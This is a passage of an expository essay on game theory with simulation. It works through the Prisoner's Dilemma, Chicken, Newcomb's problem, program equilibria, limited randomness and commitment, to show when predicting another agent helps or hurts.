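# Agents That Simulate Each Other: Mutual Prediction, Commitment and the Limits of Exploitation

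## What does it mean for one player to simulate another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its players may be people, firms, states or computer programs. In the standard set-up, each player can reason about what the others will do but acts without seeing their choices. In the game theory of simulation, however, one player, the simulator, can learn before choosing what another, the simulated player, will do.

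The simulator might run a copy of the other player in a copy of the situation, or read the other player's source code and reason about what it does. Between humans this is mostly a thought experiment, and philosophers have argued over one version of it since the 1960s. It is more practical between programs, because anyone who has a program's code can run it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, had AI agents in mind for this reason and hoped simulation would make up for a lack of trust. It does in some games, but in others it helps one player at the other's expense or leaves both worse off.

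### Three games and a small vocabulary

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, and these wants need not be selfish.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story in which the police question two prisoners separately. Each can keep silent, which counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which counts as defecting. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

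| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0), so it *dominates* cooperating, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. If both players defect, they get 1 each. Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. But if both switched to cooperating together, they would get 3 each, a *strict Pareto improvement*, which is a change that makes every player better off.

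Other payoffs can produce the same dilemma. Let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. Grim (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, with R also greater than the average of S and T so that players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs above meet both requirements, the second because R is 3 and the average of S and T is 2.5.

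In matching pennies two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, whichever sides come up, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. A *pure strategy* picks one action for certain, while a *mixed strategy* picks at random, with a set probability for each action. In the game's only equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy that shows heads with probability 1/2, and each expects a payoff of 0.

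Chicken is about two drivers heading straight at each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here the best response is always to do the opposite of the other driver. That makes two pure equilibria, one in which the row player swerves and one in which the column player does, and each driver prefers the one where the other gives way. There is a mixed equilibrium as well. If the other driver swerves with probability p, swerving brings 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p and driving straight brings 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. The two are equal at p = ½, where each driver expects 2.5. (In the 2023 paper Kovařík and colleagues describe the mixed equilibrium of Chicken and similar games as worse for both players than either pure one. With these payoffs that is not so, because the driver who gives way in a pure equilibrium gets only 2.)

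A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the other players can force on her when she best-responds to them, so no equilibrium can give her less. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) informally describes this as how badly a player fares if everyone else conspires to make her miserable. The minimax value is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the worst the other player can do is defect. It is 2 in Chicken, where the worst is to drive straight, and 0 in matching pennies, where the worst is to toss a fair coin.

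A *Stackelberg leader* is a player who commits first to a strategy that the other player sees and best-responds to. Leading helps in Chicken, where the leader commits to driving straight, the follower swerves to get 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 4. It doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the follower defects regardless and the leader does best to defect too. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to heads always loses, while one who commits to tossing a fair coin gets 0 on average.

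A player who is sure that a simulator is watching and will best-respond is in the leader's position, whether it wants to be or not. Much then depends on exactly what the simulator can see, as matching pennies suggests.

### What simulation reveals, to whom and at what price

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. *Pure-strategy simulation* reveals the exact action, including the result of any randomisation. *Mixed-strategy simulation* reveals the probabilities of the actions but not which action chance will draw. The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors against a robot that picks each action with probability one third. An opponent who uses pure-strategy simulation learns the robot's next move and wins every time, while one who uses mixed-strategy simulation learns only the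 three probabilities, which are no help.

The robot's owner could instead do the randomising, by drawing lots between a robot that only plays rock, one that only plays paper and one that only plays scissors. The overall odds would be the same, but even mixed-strategy simulation would now reveal the move, because the draw would take place before the simulation. Randomness protects a player only if the simulator can't learn the outcome before moving. A program that draws on physical noise at the last moment has this protection, but one whose "random" numbers come from a seed that the simulator also has does not. Kovařík and colleagues turned to mixed-strategy simulation in 2024 because they thought that, for this reason, perfect foresight of an AI agent's actions might often be unrealistic.

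A simulator may also see its opponent's whole program, rather than just a strategy. An action, or a list of probabilities, describes what a player does in one situation, while a program can take its opponent's code as input and treat different opponents differently. For example, a program might cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everyone else. Reading its code reveals what would have made it cooperate, which someone who learns only that it is about to defect can't tell. In a *program game*, the players submit programs that receive each other's source code and then choose the actions.

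It also matters whether only one player can simulate the other or both can. If only one can, the other player has a strategy and the simulator finds it out. If both can, it is no longer obvious what there is to find out, because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, two programs that each begin by running the other never finish.

In both papers by Kovařík et al., only one player can simulate the other, and doing so has a fixed cost. To avoid that cost, the player will sometimes be tempted to trust the other without simulating, and the other may count on this. The 2023 model also assumes that the simulated player either does not learn whether a simulation took place or cannot react to it. In ordinary Stackelberg games, by contrast, the leader normally knows that the follower is watching. Work on program games mostly assumes instead that both players can read each other's code at no cost.

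These features can combine in other ways. Kovařík and colleagues mention the "translucent players" of Halpern and Pass, who in effect all simulate each other, unreliably but at no cost. So a claim like "simulation helps cooperation" is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the kind of simulation, who simulates, and at what cost.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known predictor in this literature comes from philosophy. In *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted this one. If it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it predicted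 that the agent would take both ("two-boxing"), it left the opaque box empty.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because it pays $1,000 more whichever choice was predicted. Yet one-boxers tend to leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for this conflict to arise, as Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Let b be the agent's probability that the prediction is right given one-boxing, a the probability that it is right given two-boxing, and r the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. In millions of dollars, the agent expects b conditional on one-boxing and (1 − a) + r conditional on two-boxing. One-boxing therefore has the higher conditional expectation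 when b > 1 − a + r, or equivalently when the average of a and b exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 here. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the conditional expectation is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

The answer depends on whether conditional expectation is the right thing to maximise. According to *evidential decision theory*, it is. Under *causal decision theory*, only what the act brings about counts, and the act cannot bring about a prediction that already exists. Taking both boxes therefore adds a thousand, whatever the probability that the million is in the box. Causal decision theorists respond to the objection that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes a conciliatory position, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition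 to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, even though two-boxing remains the rational act once the boxes are filled.

For game theory I think that concession is worth more than it is for philosophy, and program games show why.

Someone who submits a program chooses its disposition before the opponent reads it, so the choice causally affects what the opponent does. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore analyse program games from the viewpoint of the people who submit the programs, using ordinary Nash equilibrium. They add that this sidesteps the question of how the program itself should reason.

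Lewis wanted to show that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner serves as the predictor, being a more or less faithful replica of oneself in the same situation. Lewis considered simulation the predictive process "par excellence", and a replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. He would still have taken the thousand, however alike the prisoners were. How alike the players must be for cooperation to have the higher conditional expectation depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if the players choose alike with probability q, cooperating has a conditional expectation of 3q and defecting one of q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is therefore better by this measure only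 when q exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5005 for Lewis's payoffs.

### A predictor with a rule and a simulator with goals

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no goals. It fills the box or leaves it empty according to a fixed rule, and the puzzle is only about the agent's choice. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) identify this as the main difference between the philosophical literature and their own models, in which the simulator is also a player.

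The difference is large even when the prediction is perfect in both cases. If a machine learns a player's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and copies it, the player gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the player should cooperate. A simulator that tries to maximize its own payoff in the table defects whatever it learns, so the simulated player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Similarly, a predictor in Newcomb's problem that would rather keep its money always leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent chooses between nothing and a thousand dollars.

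A simulator with goals may also decide not to simulate the other player if doing so uses resources, and the other player will take that into account. Neither player's behaviour is then fixed, so the theorist has to find an equilibrium between them. To get the copying machine's results, such a simulator would have to commit in advance to copying, and the other player would have to know about the commitment.

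### Early history

The idea of committing to a conditional choice is older than program games. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, trace it to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining, and credit Nigel Howard's 1971 book on *metagames* with the first study of conditional commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They describe a metagame as a game in which one player at a time picks a rule for responding to the other's action, while the other player simply picks an action.

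One layer of simulation is not enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If the first player's rule is to copy, the second player does best to cooperate, but then the first player would get 5 instead of 3 by switching to always defecting. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if a second layer is added, in which the second player responds to the first player's *rule*, cooperating with a copier and defecting against anyone else. If the first player then drops the copying rule, its payoff falls from 3 to 1 at best, and if the second player defects against the copier, its payoff also falls from 3 to 1.

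One way for a player to respond to another's rule, rather than to its action, is to read the other's source code. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard (not the Howard of metagame theory) in 1988 independently described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee wrote his program in the language of recursion theory and Howard wrote his in BASIC.

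Howard (1988) also discusses a looser argument for cooperating, made by Anatol Rapoport in 1966. Rapoport reasoned that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, as two good students doing the same sum will get the same answer, so each should choose as if choosing for both. He did not insist on this argument, and later came to accept Nigel Howard's metagames. Players that compare code can check whether they think alike instead of assuming it.

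Ken Binmore proposed in 1987 that players modelled as computing machines might begin by swapping their Gödel numbers, each of which encodes a whole program. He wanted rational players to be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. LaVictoire and colleagues note that, even with this exchange, he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Moshe Tennenholtz gave the subject its present form in 2004 by treating the choice of a program as a move in a game of its own. He called a Nash equilibrium of that game a *program equilibrium*.

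## What can an adversary take from a player it simulates perfectly?

In this section, an adversary is a simulator that uses what it learns to push the simulated player's payoff as low as possible. Few simulators have this as their goal, but in a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, any simulator that maximises its own payoff also minimises the other player's. The worst case is useful in other games too, because the simulated player can secure at least as much against any simulator as she can against an adversary.

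### How low the payoff can go

The floor depends on the kind of simulation. Write u(a, b) for the simulated player's payoff when she plays b and the simulator plays a. Under pure-strategy simulation the adversary sees b and answers with whichever a makes u(a, b) smallest, so an action is worth only its own worst case to her. She should pick the action with the best worst case, and her floor is

max over b of (min over a of u(a, b)).

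A player can't raise her guaranteed payoff by randomising. The adversary sees the result of every draw, so a mixed strategy guarantees the player only an average of its actions' worst-case payoffs, which can't exceed the highest of them.

Under mixed-strategy simulation the adversary sees her probabilities, σ, but has to answer before it knows what chance will draw. If u(a, σ) is her expected payoff, her floor becomes

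max over σ of (min over a of u(a, σ)).

This is never lower than the floor under pure-strategy simulation, because her mixed strategies include playing one action with certainty.

In matching pennies, a simulated player can guarantee herself more if the simulator sees only her probabilities and not the coin she will show. Suppose she is the column player, who wins when the coins differ. A simulator that sees her coin will match it, so she gets −1 whether she shows heads or tails, and her floor is −1. If the simulator sees only that she will show heads with probability p, she expects 1 − 2p when it shows heads and 2p − 1 when it shows tails. One of these is negative unless p = ½, when both are 0, so she can guarantee 0 by tossing a fair coin.

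Rock-paper-scissors works the same way, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Each action loses to another, so the simulated player's floor under pure-strategy simulation is −1. If the simulator instead knows only that she plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, she expects s − r against paper, r − p against scissors and p − s against rock. These three numbers always add up to 0, so the smallest is below 0 unless all three are 0, which requires r = p = s = ⅓. Even a slight lean towards one action can therefore be exploited. If she plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two 30 per cent each, the simulator can play paper every time and win an average of 0.1 a round.

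In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the kind of simulation doesn't change the payoff a player can guarantee herself. Each game has a single safest action (defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, swerving in Chicken), and it guarantees her that payoff even if an adversary predicts it.

In all three of the previous section's games, the floor under mixed-strategy simulation equals the minimax value. The minimax value describes an adversary that fixes its mixture first and a player who best-responds, while the floor describes the reverse order, in which she fixes her mixture and the adversary best-responds. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 explains why the order doesn't matter. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the best worst case over one player's mixtures equals the lowest payoff to which the other player's mixtures can hold her. The theorem also covers games that are not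 zero-sum, since one can imagine an adversary whose payoff is minus hers. So in a two-player game, learning a careful player's probabilities gives an adversary no power over her that it didn't already have.

In a zero-sum game this common number is called the *value* of the game. A player whose mixture secures the value loses nothing by publishing her probabilities in advance, as long as she keeps the result of the draw secret.

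### What the draw is worth

A game in Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper shows how much a simulator can gain from seeing a player's random draw. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays her 1. With N = 10 and no simulation, she picks uniformly at random, so any guess matches with probability 1/10 and the simulator's expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the simulator can see her number, it wins 1 every time. This is an improvement of 1.8, the most it would pay to simulate her.

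To any outsider, paying that much is a waste. At a price of 1.5, for instance, the simulator gains only 0.3, moving from −0.8 to −0.5, while the simulated player falls from 0.8 to −1.

Kovařík and colleagues define the *value of information* of simulation as the simulator's expected payoff when it responds to the other player's actual action, minus the best expected payoff it could get knowing only the probabilities of her actions. In the guessing game, if the simulated player's likeliest number has probability q, the simulator can get 2q − 1 by always guessing that number. Simulation raises this to 1, a gain of 2 − 2q. The gain is 1.8 if she chooses uniformly among ten numbers, and 0 if she always picks seven, because the probabilities already reveal her choice. Simulation is therefore most valuable against a player who randomises well.

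They also prove a result for all zero-sum games. Suppose the simulator gets v and the simulated player −v in the ordinary equilibrium. Once simulation is available, every equilibrium gives the simulator at least v and the simulated player at most −v, whatever amount simulating deducts from the simulator's payoff. When that deduction is not negative, the proof is short. The simulator can always skip the simulation and play its old equilibrium strategy, which secures v. Since the two players' payoffs sum to zero before the deduction, the simulated player can't get more than −v. She therefore never has a reason to welcome pure-strategy simulation in a zero-sum game, though she sometimes does in other games, which the next section covers.

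### How much randomness a player needs

A fair coin protects a player for one round of matching pennies. For n rounds she needs n fair coins, unless she can use fewer, perhaps by reusing old tosses in some complicated way.

In repeated matching pennies, a player with fewer than one random bit per round can't guarantee breaking even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, proved that if she has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, the opponent has a strategy that wins at least γ a round on average. The opponent in their proof knows her program but not her random bits, so it is a mixed-strategy simulator that also watches the play. It lists every string of bits she might have and works out what her program would do with each. In every round it predicts the move that most of the remaining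 strings lead to, then eliminates the strings that would have produced a different move from the one she made.

The simplest case is a player who tosses a coin only once for two rounds and shows the result both times. The opponent breaks even on average in the first round, learns the result of the toss, and is certain to win the second. The player has one random bit fewer than the two she needs, and she loses one unit on average.

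In general, let p be the share of surviving strings that agree with the majority. In that round the opponent expects to win 2p − 1 and learns an average of −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) bits from her move, with logarithms to base 2. These two amounts add up to exactly 1 at p = ½, where the opponent expects to win nothing but learns a whole bit, and at p = 1, where it learns nothing but is certain to win 1. For values of p in between, they add up to more than 1. Since the opponent can learn at most n(1 − γ) bits in total, it expects to win at least γn over the n rounds. With 60 coins for 100 rounds, she loses at least 40 units on average.

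A pair of strategies is a *γ-Nash equilibrium* if neither player could gain more than γ a round by deviating. Budinich and Fortnow also show that this bound is tight in the sense that the repeated game has such an equilibrium exactly when both players have at least n(1 − γ) random bits. In their construction, both players toss coins until the coins run out and then follow fixed patterns, one always showing heads and the other alternating. Each could win all of the remaining rounds by exploiting the other's pattern, but this would gain only γ a round when averaged over the whole game.

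Playing perfectly for a while and then not randomising at all is the right plan, though it may seem wasteful. *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) covers all repeated two-player zero-sum games and measures randomness by *strategic entropy*, roughly the number of bits of uncertainty that a strategy can leave an opponent who knows it. Let U(h) be the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee in a single round with a mixture of at most h bits. Neyman and Okada prove that over a long game, a player with h bits a round can secure the *concavification* of U at h per round, meaning the height at h of the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below U. This can be higher than U(h), and she achieves it by using more than h bits in some rounds and fewer in others.

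In matching pennies, how a player spreads her randomness over the rounds makes a large difference. With half a bit per round, she could toss a biased coin every round that lands heads about 89 per cent of the time. An opponent who wins by matching and knows the bias plays heads every round and wins about 0.78 per round on average. If she instead tosses a fair coin in half of the rounds and plays predictably in the others, she loses only 0.5 per round on average. The curve U rises from −1 at zero bits to 0 at one bit and lies below the straight line between those points, so its concavification is that line. Neyman and Okada's general theorem therefore gives the same rate of loss as Budinich and Fortnow's argument.

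With zero bits of randomness a round, a player can guarantee herself only her floor under pure-strategy simulation. A player with a small memory can come close to zero bits a round in a long game, even if she chooses her strategy by a perfectly fair lottery. In earlier work, which they summarise, Neyman and Okada considered a player who picks at random among *finite automata*, simple machines with a fixed number m of internal states. The number of different machines of a given size is limited, so the choice supplies at most about m log m bits, up to a constant factor. If the game is long compared with m log m, an unrestricted opponent works out which machine it faces and can then hold the player to her floor in pure actions.

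Players need fresh randomness in every round because their interests conflict. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the result for matching pennies to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness, showing that the number of random bits must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But the paper also found a class of games in which a fixed number of bits is enough however long the game lasts. In these games, each player has some equilibrium that gives her more than her minimax value. The players can then be predictable for most of the game, because anyone who exploits this stands to lose later gains.

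All of this assumes an opponent that can search every string of bits, which takes exponential time. Realistic opponents can't, so cryptography may help against them. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, a player can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time opponent can tell from real coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow show that n^δ truly random bits, for any δ above 0, are then enough to come very close to equilibrium in n rounds of matching pennies. If one-way functions don't exist, this few random bits are no longer enough, and Hubáček and colleagues show that this also holds for all two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium needs randomness. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

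So a program can publish its code and still be safe from a realistic opponent, as long as its seed stays secret.

### The Adversarial Offer

A player's floor is the payoff she can secure, but she can end up with less if she ignores the fact that another player is predicting her. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues that this happens to anyone who follows causal decision theory in its usual form.

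In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 into each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys, it contains the $3 only if she predicted wrongly, so his expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. If she were a perfect predictor, he would lose the whole dollar every time. He would do better by buying nothing, which is what evidential decision theory recommends.

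A causal decision theorist reasons differently, because his choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he decides, that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is full with probability ½ or more. He expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

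The seller can profit with much less accuracy than this. If she predicts his purchase with probability ½ + ε, she makes a profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) into the box she expects him to leave. At 55 per cent accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she puts in $2.10, the buyer still thinks one box is worth more than its price, and she earns about five cents a sale. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

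They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and many of them consider vulnerability to one a sign of irrationality.

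The buyer can defend himself by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss, he has at least an even chance of the $3 and expects to gain at least $0.50. A fair coin gives the same protection in matching pennies. Oesterheld and Conitzer have two answers to this defence. First, causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, so it permits a buyer who never tosses one. Second, the seller can change the rules and empty both boxes if she sees the buyer use a coin. Randomising then causes a loss, so a causal decision theorist won't do it and can be exploited as before. Detecting a coin toss inside someone's head seems no more far-fetched than predicting the choice itself. And a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code.

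Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that the agent would still endorse it on learning that he had made it. This changes nothing in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer, it leaves the buyer with no ratifiable option. If he learns that he is going to buy one box, he concludes that the other is probably full and prefers that one. If he learns that he is going to decline, he concludes that both are probably full and wants to buy. With an unpredictable coin, he could buy each box with probability ½, which is ratifiable and also makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, he again has no ratifiable option.

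The buyer's remaining option is to decline, but he needs a justification that doesn't also make him give up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities for what is in the boxes instead of settling on one, including a set on which the first box is probably empty and a set on which the second is. He would then judge each option by the probabilities that make it look worst, and choose the option that looks best on that basis. Both purchases look bad under this rule, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whichever probabilities he uses. The rule is close to the one that gives the payoff floors above. Its drawback is that it leaves him worse off whenever a seller is not trying to exploit him.

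Another proposal is to let the buyer follow the plan he would have committed to in advance. This avoids the Dutch book, because on Monday he can see that paying $0.20 is worse than planning to refuse everything. It doesn't help with the single offer, where there is no earlier decision.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can answer that a theory of choice was never meant for agents whom others can predict. That restriction is tolerable for humans, who seldom meet such a seller, but much less so for a program, because anyone who has the code can set up the offer and has a reason to. The buyer's payoff floor is 0 in every version of the offer, since he can always refuse. The seller's foresight can push him below that only if he treats her prediction as independent of what he is about to do.

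### A password and a joint venture

When a game isn't zero-sum, a simulator that takes as much as it can may end up with nothing to take. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in the 2023 paper. One player proposes a start-up to another. If the second player accepts, the business succeeds and is worth 100 to each. She then puts the profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. The proposer can leave the account alone or make one guess at the password. If he guesses right, he steals her share and gets 200, while she gets −10 because of the opportunities she passed up. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail and gets −999, while she gets 123.

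Without simulation, her money is safe. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so if she picks one at random, a guess is almost certain to fail. Guessing would be better for the proposer than getting 100 only if his chance of success were above about 92 per cent. So he leaves the account alone, she knows he will, and they go into business.

Now suppose the proposer can simulate her choice of password. He learns it exactly and gets 200, minus the cost of the simulation, instead of 100, so he gains by simulating whenever it costs less than 100. She can foresee the theft, and since accepting would leave her with −10, she turns the venture down. If refusing leaves each of them with 0, for example, both end up 100 worse off than they would have been without simulation, even though no theft takes place.

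A promise from the proposer not to simulate the other player doesn't help, because he gains by breaking it once the money is in the account. He must be unable to simulate her, or simulating her must cost him more than he would gain. Both players, including the proposer, would therefore prefer simulation to be prohibitively expensive.

The kind of simulation matters here, as it did in matching pennies. If the proposer could learn only *how* she picks her password, and she picked it uniformly at random, he would learn nothing useful and the venture would go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that in some games the simulated player needs some privacy, and mixed-strategy simulation leads to better outcomes overall than pure-strategy simulation.

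## When does the simulator lose by knowing too much?

In the joint venture, the simulator lost money because the other player stayed away. A simulator can also lose to a player who stays and takes advantage of being simulated. If she is certain that it will foresee her action and best-respond, she is effectively a Stackelberg leader and can pick the action that leads to the result she likes most. She doesn't have to promise anything, because the simulator responds to the action it foresees just as it would if she had committed to it.

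Kovařík and colleagues proved a version of this in 2023. If the simulator receives even a small subsidy for using pure-strategy simulation, it always simulates, and in every equilibrium the simulated player leads with the action that suits her best. If simulation is free but not subsidised, there can also be equilibria in which the simulator sometimes doesn't simulate.

### Chicken against an omniscient driver

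Suppose one driver in Chicken can foresee what the other will do, and both know this. The other driver goes straight, as any leader in Chicken would, and gets 4. The omniscient driver swerves and gets 2, less than the 2.5 it would expect in the mixed equilibrium without foresight. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings* (1983), which uses game theory to examine how a being with godlike powers would fare against ordinary people.

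Foresight hurts the omniscient driver because the other driver knows about it. If she didn't know and kept swerving half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, the omniscient driver would get 4 when she swerved and 2 when she didn't, an average of 3. Its foresight therefore raises its average payoff by 0.5 while it is secret and lowers it by 0.5 once she knows.

The omniscient driver's loss also depends on what would have happened without the prediction. It loses 2 if the other driver would have given way, and nothing if the omniscient driver would have given way anyway. Kovařík and colleagues point out that in some games simulation can even benefit the simulator. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The mixed equilibrium is worse for both than either pure one, because they often end up apart. Simulation brings them together,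 although at the place the simulated player prefers.

### The commitment game

Chicken has three equilibria, so one can always argue about which of them to compare with. Kovařík and colleagues also give an example with only one, which they call the commitment game. The simulator chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

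Without simulation, the column player prefers Left whatever the row player does, because Left gives it 3 rather than 2 against Up and 1 rather than 0 against Down. The row player's best response to Left is Down, so the only equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1.

Now let the row player simulate the column player with no deduction from its payoff. If the column player chooses Left, the simulator plays Down and she gets 1. If she chooses Right, it plays Up and she gets 2. She therefore switches to Right, and the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

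The simulator can decline to look, and when simulation is free, the old equilibrium remains. If the simulator plays Down without looking and the column player chooses Left, neither gains by changing. But the equilibrium is no longer *trembling-hand perfect*, meaning that it doesn't survive when players might make small mistakes. Looking is free and would help if the column player chose Right by mistake, so the simulator has a reason to look. If it looks with probability s and otherwise plays Down, the column player gets 1 from Left and 2s from Right, so she switches to Right once she expects the simulator to look more than half the time. If simulation is subsidized, the simulator always looks and the old equilibrium disappears.

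A modest price for simulation doesn't remove the problem either. At a price of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the column player chooses Right 90 per cent of the time. The simulator's expected payoff is 0.9, even lower than when simulation is free. The old equilibrium, in which the simulator plays Down without simulating and gets 2, also exists at this price. Other equilibria disappear only when the price exceeds 2/3, the most the information can be worth in this game.

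### What a leader is guaranteed

The simulated player gained in both games, but leading doesn't always help. In matching pennies, a leader who has to show heads or tails first always loses. The general guarantee applies to leaders who can commit to a mixed strategy, which corresponds to mixed-strategy simulation.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compare a finite two-player game in which the players choose simultaneously with one in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and the follower best-responds. They prove that leading is at least as good for the leader as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the payoffs are *generic*, roughly meaning that they contain no coincidental ties. It is also at least as good as any *correlated equilibrium*, in which a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player and neither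 gains by disobeying.

The leader can always commit to her strategy from the Nash equilibrium she likes best. The follower may then have several best responses, but the leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over some of them, so at least one gives her that much or more. With generic payoffs, the leader can shift her probabilities very slightly to make the follower strictly prefer that response.

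This last step can fail when the follower's best replies are tied, and the leader's payoff may then depend on how the follower breaks the tie. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), an earlier report on the same model, shows that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. The guarantee is that the lowest payoff in this interval is at least as high as the leader's lowest equilibrium payoff, and the highest is at least as high as the leader's highest equilibrium payoff. Most of the conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

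The guarantee covers only the leader. In the commitment game, seeing probabilities rather than actions leaves the simulator worse off. Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability q. The simulator gets 1 − q from Up and 2q from Down, so it plays Up as long as q is below 1/3, and the column player then gets 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. By setting q just under 1/3, she gets almost 2.33, compared with 2 when the simulator can see her exact action. The simulator gets only about 0.67, which is its minimax value, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold it to.

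*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in non-degenerate games (those without certain ties), whenever a leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. Driving straight in Chicken is an example. So if a leader can get more by committing than she would in any Nash equilibrium, as the column player can here, her best commitment must be a mixed strategy.

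### Agent Simulates Predictor

In "Agent Simulates Predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent is the one who knows too much. It has enough computing power to run the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about the agent in general terms.

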